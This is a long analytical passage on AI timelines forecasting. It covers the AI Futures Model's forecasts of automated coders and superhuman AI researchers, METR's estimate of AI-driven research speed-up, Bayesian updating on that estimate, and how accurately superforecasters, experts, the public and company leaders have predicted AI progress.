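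The group's favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift and d is the time the excess takes to double. Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving May 2028.

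The inputs come partly from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, whose estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the uplift above 1 doubled every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview had arrived ahead of the long-run trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to five out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. A doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the Automated Coder's arrival forward to November 2027. An earlier METR study of software developers had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 with the same five-month doubling time puts the Automated Coder in spring 2030.

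The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index, which is roughly a year's progress. The model extrapolates that relation, and each forecaster guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

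All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He had chosen the inputs without first working out what dates they would give. But the methods use the same projections of effective computation, so an error in those projections would shift all three dates together.

| Automated Coder, forecasts of August 2026 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
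| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median had been mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project, so this was a modest change. Lifland and Halstead both made their dates later to allow for mistakes they had not thought of. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The next large surprise pointed toward earlier dates.

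### From a doubling to 1.7

METR's figure of 2 includes every cause of faster progress, while the AI Futures Model predicts only the part that AI causes. Lifland and colleagues put that part at 1.7. One way to get there is to treat the speed-up as a product of factors and give AI 80% of it on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 = 1.74

Starting from the measured 1.9 instead of a doubling gives 1.67. Simple addition, with AI responsible for 80% of the extra speed, gives 1.8 from a doubling and 1.72 from 1.9. The result therefore depends much more on the inputs than on the method of calculation. METR's looser range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.4, and the 1.4 for all developers becomes 1.3. If AI's share were 40%, a doubling would also give only 1.3. The dates also don't match, because the index measures the average pace over a year, while METR's 80% applies to the acceleration at the end of that year.

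Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The group had published those settings less than three months earlier. In August, it had estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed of its *AI 2027* scenario, but it now estimated that the AI-caused speed-up was five months ahead of that scenario. Much of this change arises because the two estimates compare different quantities with the scenario.

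A calculation by Ajeya Cotra, who took no part in her METR colleagues' study, helps to explain why 1.7 looked so unlikely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress means speeding up the researchers by much more than two. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, because training computation also grows. And researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so working four times as fast might only double the rate at which they improve the algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share w of progress, and AI makes researchers L times faster, the overall speed-up is

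S = (1 − w) + w × √L

| How much faster researchers work | Source of the figure | Speed-up if w = 1/2 | Speed-up if w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Greenblatt's private estimate | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's median in August (coding only) | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff survey, April (coding only) | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, informal reports, autumn | 2.23 | 2.64 |

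The formula is a simplification, and coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the figures in the middle rows are on the high side. Anyone who believed the top two rows would have expected an overall speed-up of no more than about 1.3. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cotra calculates that a true doubling would require a labour speed-up of four to nine times, and raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

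Ten is close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported. The forecasters had discounted such reports with good reason. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and for counting one missing response as a "no". It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. If the doubling is real, the discount looks too large in hindsight.

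### Keeping the futures that match

The forecasters now had a model whose simulated futures mostly disagreed with the present. Their first response was to leave every parameter range alone and discard the runs that did not match. For any date t,

P(SAR by t | match) = matching runs that reach SAR by t / all matching runs

Keeping only the runs that match the observation is an application of Bayes' rule, with a likelihood of one for those runs and zero for the rest. It updates every parameter at once and doesn't require a new theory of what went wrong. Runs in which AI was already good at choosing experiments match the observation far more often than other runs, so the update also changes the forecast of what happens next.

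Among the futures that passed the first filter, the median date for SAR was February 2027, three months after the report. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. The futures that passed the first filter had usually accelerated even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, so the second condition removed many of them and moved the predicted date later.

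Filtering leaves few runs to forecast from. Out of a thousand simulated futures, fewer than forty would pass the first condition, and each further condition would leave fewer. With forty runs, the 95% interval for the true median covers about the middle third of the surviving dates. A faster computer could run enough simulations to fix this, but the survivors would still come from the edges of ranges that people guessed. Someone choosing a range for research taste thinks hard about the middle and less about how far the top twentieth should extend, yet the filtered forecast depends mostly on that top twentieth.

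The filter also treats 1.7 as exact. A less strict method keeps every run and weights it by how probable METR's estimate would be if that run were true. Suppose that AI speeds up progress in November by a factor of 1.2 in 60% of the simulated futures, 1.4 in 36% and 1.7 in 4%. Suppose also that METR's range of 1.2 to 2.4, after the adjustment for AI's share, is an 80% interval with errors normal on a logarithmic scale.

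| AI-caused speed-up | Share of runs before | Relative likelihood of METR's estimate | Share after weighting | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60% | 0.44 | 45% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 36% | 0.77 | 48% | 0% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 1.00 | 7% | 100% |

Because the measurement is so rough, the model's estimate should stay fairly close to what it was before. The weighting probably favors the earlier estimate too much, because METR's range is a considered judgement by people who had seen much more than the benchmark scores and who may have started out doubtful themselves. But 7% is far from 100%, and the February 2027 median is at the 100% end.

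### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues did not rest their case on the filtered model. They ran several cruder forecasts of SAR next to it.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift in software research per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
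| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

Most of these estimates leave out any speed-up from further automation, so their dates are too late if that feedback exists. The staff reports may be exaggerated, which would make the last date too early. Davidson's model assumes a software-only singularity, which Erdil considered unlikely in the near term. The choice between the two dates for uplift per index point depends on whether AI was already giving meaningful help a year earlier. If it was not, all of the speed-up has happened since then, so the trend is steeper and the date is July.

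The agreement among the six rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share sources. Some start from METR's estimate and others from Anthropic's internal figures, and the research-taste row uses a simplified version of the model that had just failed. Benjamin Todd also extrapolated the automation figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027, but he used the same graph. The simpler methods do show that the 2027 dates don't depend on the few extreme runs that passed the filter, since extending the recent trend without the AI Futures Model still gives 2027 or 2028.

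All the forecasters finally judged SAR likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's median for SAR in August had been the end of 2028, so it moved earlier by at least a year. Lifland's forecast changed more. Linear interpolation between his August dates gives the Automated Coder about an 18% chance of arriving before 2028, and SAR is a harder milestone, so his chance of SAR by then can hardly have been above 20%. Moving from 20% to over 50% multiplies the odds by more than four. A confirmed doubling of the pace of progress, mostly due to AI, could well be four times as probable if SAR arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. A 1.4-fold acceleration could not justify so large an update, though METR's study was only the largest of several reasons the group gave.

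### Trusting the model or replacing it

A result to which a model gave less than one chance in twenty-five is also evidence against the model. Imagine a forecaster who in October puts 80% on the AI Futures Model being about right and 20% on some alternative that gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a 25% chance. The alternative might be a model in which AI helps with research earlier than expected but then meets a bottleneck. If 1.7 is correct, the weights become

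0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the model
0.20 × 0.25 = 0.050 for the alternative

and the model's share falls from 80% to 0.032/0.082, or 39%. The 4% is an upper limit, and it belongs to Kokotajlo's settings. If another forecaster's settings had given the result 1%, trust in that version would fall to 14%.

This changes the forecast because the filtered model and the alternative give different probabilities for what comes next. If the filtered model gives SAR an 85% chance of arriving before 2028 and the alternative gives it 40%, someone who filters the runs but keeps 80% trust in the model ends up at 76%. Also lowering that trust to 39% brings the forecast down to 58%. Filtering alone uses the surprise to select the model's fastest runs but does not account for what the surprise implies about the model itself.

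Possible error in METR's figure makes it weaker evidence against the model. In the weighting example, a true speed-up of 1.7 has only a 4% chance under the model, but METR has a 16% chance of estimating 1.7 or more, since a true speed-up of 1.4 would quite often produce such an estimate. If the alternative assigns a 25% chance to a true speed-up of 1.7, 45% to 1.4 and 30% to 1.2, the same estimate has a 26% chance under it. The model then keeps 72% of the weight. A forecaster who doubts the measurement therefore has less reason either to filter the model or to abandon it.

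Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the model's parameter values and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. Until they find it, the simple extrapolations deserve a good share of the weight, since they at least start from the pace METR observed.

### The evidence that stayed private

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. Halving the share of acceleration credited to AI brings 1.7 down to 1.3.

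Outsiders cannot assign a likelihood to evidence they have not seen, but they can estimate how likely METR would have been to announce a doubling if the true speedup were, say, 1.3. Suppose someone starts with even odds between 1.3 and 2, and thinks METR had a 60% chance of announcing a doubling if the true figure were 2 and a 15% chance if it were 1.3. They should end up 80% sure of the doubling. If they had less faith in METR's judgement and raised the 15% to 30%, they should end up 67% sure. In both cases the report shifts the odds, but much less than seeing the data might.

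METR's record gives some grounds for the higher figure. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, and by Mowshowitz's account its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. It was also willing to contradict the company, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work. However, METR admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic withdrew that part midway.

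The private version of Anthropic's August risk report supports the same conclusion as METR's study. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just below two, that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. This at most partly confirms METR's study, because both estimates draw on the same company's records.

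### What forecasters could have known in October

Mowshowitz asked why anyone needed three people from METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in a system card published about six weeks before the study. Mowshowitz had made the major changes to his own views earlier, and he made only minor ones after reading METR's report.

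The conservation of expected evidence supports him up to a point. A forecaster might give SAR in 2027 a 50% chance after a report of a doubling and a 20% chance after a report of little change. If the system card and the staff surveys made a doubling look as likely as not, that forecaster should have been at 35% in October, and the November report should have added only 15 points. People who went from 20% to 50% in a week either had thought a doubling very unlikely or had not considered what METR might find.

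It was still defensible to think a speed-up of 1.7 unlikely. A company's account of its own speed is weaker evidence than an outside examination, and METR had found real faults in the surveys behind such accounts. Outside readers of the August risk report could not tell whether the true figure was 1.2 or 1.9. The 4% probability is harder to defend. In April, staff had reported a fourfold coding uplift, which by Cotra's arithmetic allows an overall speed-up of 1.5 or more. A forecaster who thought those reports had even a one-in-five chance of being right should have given 1.7 a probability above 4% seven months later.

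Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If that means 45% and the AI Futures Project's "likely" means 55%, the odds differ by a factor of 1.5, about as much as the surveyed AI researchers' forecasts moved between 2022 and 2023. He adds that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates produce large differences in dates, so a plan that works only if the crucial events come in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes they won't. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

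## Which groups of forecasters predicted recent progress best

Forecasters who had read the same METR report in November 2026 still disagreed about whether the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027, and nobody can grade those forecasts yet. But many other forecasts, such as those of test scores and company revenues one to three years ahead, can already be graded. A reader who can't judge the arguments might trust the arrival dates of whichever group did best on them.

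Since 2022, superforecasters and the public have mostly expected too little AI progress, and AI experts have done somewhat better. People who worry about AI safety predicted most 2025 test scores closely, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much progress. This ranking is fairly clear, but it is much less clear whether it helps predict when transformative AI will arrive.

### How to score a probability

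A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest form of the Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the probability the forecaster gave. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (The version that runs from 0 to 2 is this one doubled.)

In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a group of experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835, which is better by 0.12. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, which is worse by less than 0.01.

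The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is the penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only when p equals q. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%, so this rule would reward false confidence.

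Superforecasters beat the public on ordinary questions, but by a modest margin. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continually updated test of such questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the superforecasters' average Brier score on it as 0.096 and the public's as about 0.121. A forecaster who is always 89% sure and right 89% of the time would score about 0.096, and one who is always 86% sure and right that often would score about 0.121.

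### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

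By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
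| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI less because they knew the field well than because they tend to expect technology to advance quickly, which makes their forecasts worse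 when a field stalls.

Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, scoring at roughly the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the rule that extends the current trend.

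Steinhardt's contest on forecasting benchmark scores produced a similar ranking. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were best calibrated, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind did worst. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

### The AI Digest survey on 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, recruiting them mostly through X and its newsletter. The 421 respondents were very different from the tournament's participants. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought it had a more than 10% chance of leading to something extremely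 bad, such as human extinction.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
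| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a good record on the benchmarks. More than a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals, and about 81% of those intervals across the five benchmarks contained the result. The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench, where many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking exercises because such scores might invite scrutiny.

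Only 58% of the intervals for revenue contained the result. The median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, the product of two errors of about equal size. First, the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an old number for OpenAI, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Second, the median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew about 4.8-fold, or 1.4 times as much.

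The survey was open when OpenAI demonstrated o3, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, so its responses also show how people reacted to a surprise. The median forecast moved from about 30% below the eventual result before the demonstration to about 10% above it afterwards, which removed most of the error.

Some of the accuracy on FrontierMath was luck, because the starting score was too high and the expected growth too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final score came from Epoch AI's, on which o3 got about 18.7%. The expected rise from 24% to 40% is a 1.67-fold increase, which would have given 31% if it had started from 18.7%.

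Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, marginally worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge accuracy, but the 30% forecast is notable because respondents had specifically doubted that AI could give useful help to people with little training in biology.

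### The LEAP panel

Both of those exercises surveyed people once, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people every month since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at the leading AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

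One of LEAP's first questions was about FrontierMath, whose problems resemble those that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. The best score at the time was 19%.

| Best FrontierMath score by the end of | Median expert | Median member of the public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | about 40% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

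Superforecasters gave roughly the same answers as the experts. The 2025 result was mildly surprising, just inside the range that the typical expert thought 50% likely. The 2026 result was very surprising. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and according to Todd, AI passed 93% more than four years before then.

Many of those who gave high forecasts had looked at progress on older benchmarks. One noted that scores on MATH rose from 7% to 90% in three years and thought 70–80% on FrontierMath was plausible by 2028. A mathematician who gave a low forecast was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math".

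LEAP also asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast in every group, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The miss is less impressive than it sounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that when LEAP asked the question, the hardest level had 15 test problems and the best models had solved one. If the later score comes from a set of the same size, each extra solution adds nearly seven points.

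The panel's forecasts of time horizons also fell behind quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

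Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December requires one doubling every 216 days, almost exactly the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. Cotra had favoured the long-term trend in January, and three months later the panel gave it more weight than she had.

The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours, their median for 2026, takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the two medians imply that the horizon would double every two and a half to three years after 2026. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, which fits better with their own forecast for 2026, and the public's was 2037.

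### How far the panel moved

In the same survey, LEAP repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. The question used the writer Nate Silver's scale, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as the industrial revolution. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them and the experts. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

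Level 9 is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. In 2025 the experts gave a 32% chance that AI would reach at least that level by 2040, and in 2026 they gave 35%, which multiplies the odds by 1.14. Between those two forecasts, coding agents appeared that led Greenblatt to double the odds of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. The experts answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

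LEAP also asked about AGI, which it defined as commercially available AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

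People may quote 2050 without its condition. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This also sits oddly with the answers about impact. The experts gave a 35% chance that AI would match the industrial revolution by 2040, but only about 20% that AGI would exist by 2039. They may think AI can transform society without meeting LEAP's definition, or they may expect the panel to be slow to agree. (The first figure is also an average across experts and the second comes from medians, which could account for some of the difference.)

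LEAP also asked forecasters what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick "rapid" progress as the best description of events. In that scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields by 2030. Murphy and colleagues report a figure of 23%, which is easy to misread as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who felt sure that progress would be moderate, but expected the panel to disagree about it, could also have answered 23%.

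### Todd's scoring and the company leaders

Todd compared forecasts by several groups, including his own, with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He ranks superforecasters and the public last, and experts above them, though he thinks experts still expected progress to be slower than it was. He thinks mostly only company leaders expected too much progress. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

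The superforecasters rank last mainly because of their older forecasts. They matched LEAP's experts on FrontierMath and were slightly more accurate on time horizons. But they underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Two of Todd's five formal forecasts were so low that the results fell above his ranges. He attributes this to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, like one from 10% to 12%, although on a steady exponential trend it takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Correcting both mistakes made his forecasts more accurate from the end of 2025.

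Safety-minded forecasters who wrote down a whole scenario instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and raised this to about 75% as more data came in. A year of predicted progress therefore took 16 to 18 months. They graded their own work, and the result depends on the averaging method, since the median across individual predictions was 84%. Revenue was again the exception. Their scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

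Company leaders look worse on a small scorecard site. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by early September and counted four as misses, three of them from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

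The site selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and it counts a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never does. Its verdict is therefore compatible with Todd's. If someone predicted an event within six months and it took twelve, the site counts a miss, but anyone who had planned for the event would have been nearly right. Nobody can apply a proper scoring rule to these predictions, because they don't include probabilities.

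### From a good record to an arrival date

By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result favours the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI results in the tournament gives about 65 to 1, which would nearly settle which group to trust if the results were independent. But the same advance in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and later models built on it won the Olympiad gold. If all four results reflect a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3 to 1, and the climate questions favour the superforecasters.

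Asking more people does not solve this problem. The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents, but they all forecast scores on the same five benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that those scores tend to rise together. If AI progress had slowed in 2025, different people would have ranked highest.

In that survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, while those who expected it later did slightly better, with 0.059. Scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. A gap between the groups at least this large would arise by chance about two times in five. Accuracy about 2025 therefore gave no reason to prefer the earlier or the later arrival dates.

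Forecasters who expected HLMI early tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but people can also expect it late because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Epoch AI cites this disagreement about benchmarks as an important difference between Lifland and Erdil. If two people expect the same scores next year but disagree about what those scores imply for HLMI, the scores cannot show which of them is right.

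Someone could also predict every benchmark correctly until 2030 and still not know whether AI will speed up economic growth enough to count as transformative. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed five groups, from academic economists to employees of AI companies. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecast. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires 20–30%. Revenue is a slightly more direct measure of economic effects, and even forecasters who expected HLMI within a few years underestimated it.

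Researchers divided participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' views on threats to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were close to zero. Since the views were about risk and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, the result does not rule out a link between accuracy on AI questions and accurate forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. A better test will come in 2030, when the tournament resolves a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

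A forecaster who does well one year may not do well the next. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, but she writes in Planned Obsolescence that her January 2026 forecast of time horizons soon looked too conservative.

Forecasting skill can also weaken when the type of question changes. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress despite their record on world politics. AI systems that make forecasts may have the same weakness. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly this success fades on other kinds.

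The error that most groups share is more useful for judging arrival dates than their ranking is. The LEAP panel, which gave a median of 2050, made FrontierMath forecasts for 2030 that came true in 2026 and a time-horizon forecast for December that nearly came true in May. This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show by how much.

Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for each type of forecaster. To help choose between arrival dates, the organisers would need to ask questions on which people who expect transformative AI early disagree with those who expect it late. The two groups are more likely to disagree about how much work AI will take over in ordinary companies than about its score on the next benchmark.

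## How much weight to give one researcher: Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

The heads of AI companies have tended to expect slightly too much progress, but they also see models that outside forecasters have never used. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in a summary of its advice to the White House that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". That autumn, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6%. Someone who can't check either view has to decide how much weight to give each.

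### What the company said

Anthropic defines powerful AI as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It can also use a computer in every way a remote worker does, work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, adds that millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

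The strength of the forecast varied with the document.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | Could come as early as 2026, or take much longer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's web page about its White House submission | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| March 2025 | The submission itself | "Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
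| January 2026 | A later essay by Amodei | As little as one to two years away, or considerably further |

The submission, Anthropic (2025), also said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took this to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by that date. For early 2027, the phrase "we expect" sounds like a probability of more than 50%, and "could" sounds like 25%. Greenblatt settled on 50%. He knew of nobody at the company besides Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark who expected powerful AI that soon.

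Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly this view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote "1–2 years away", which moved the earliest date from 2026 to January 2027. He also asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027.

### Greenblatt's 6%

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first makes Anthropic's description of the predicted AI specific enough to test. Greenblatt reads it as AI that can do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote research work of any one company in most sciences, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast was wrong.

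Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt wrote some for it based on the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches a comparable level of capability in September 2027. In October 2025, AI was about four months behind that scenario. To reach powerful AI by March 2027, the remaining events had to happen in about 60% of the time the scenario gave them.

| Month | Engineering tasks AI usually completes | Speed-up of research engineers |
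|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about an hour and a half | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | two weeks | almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | many months | 5 times |
| December 2026 | virtually all research engineering | |
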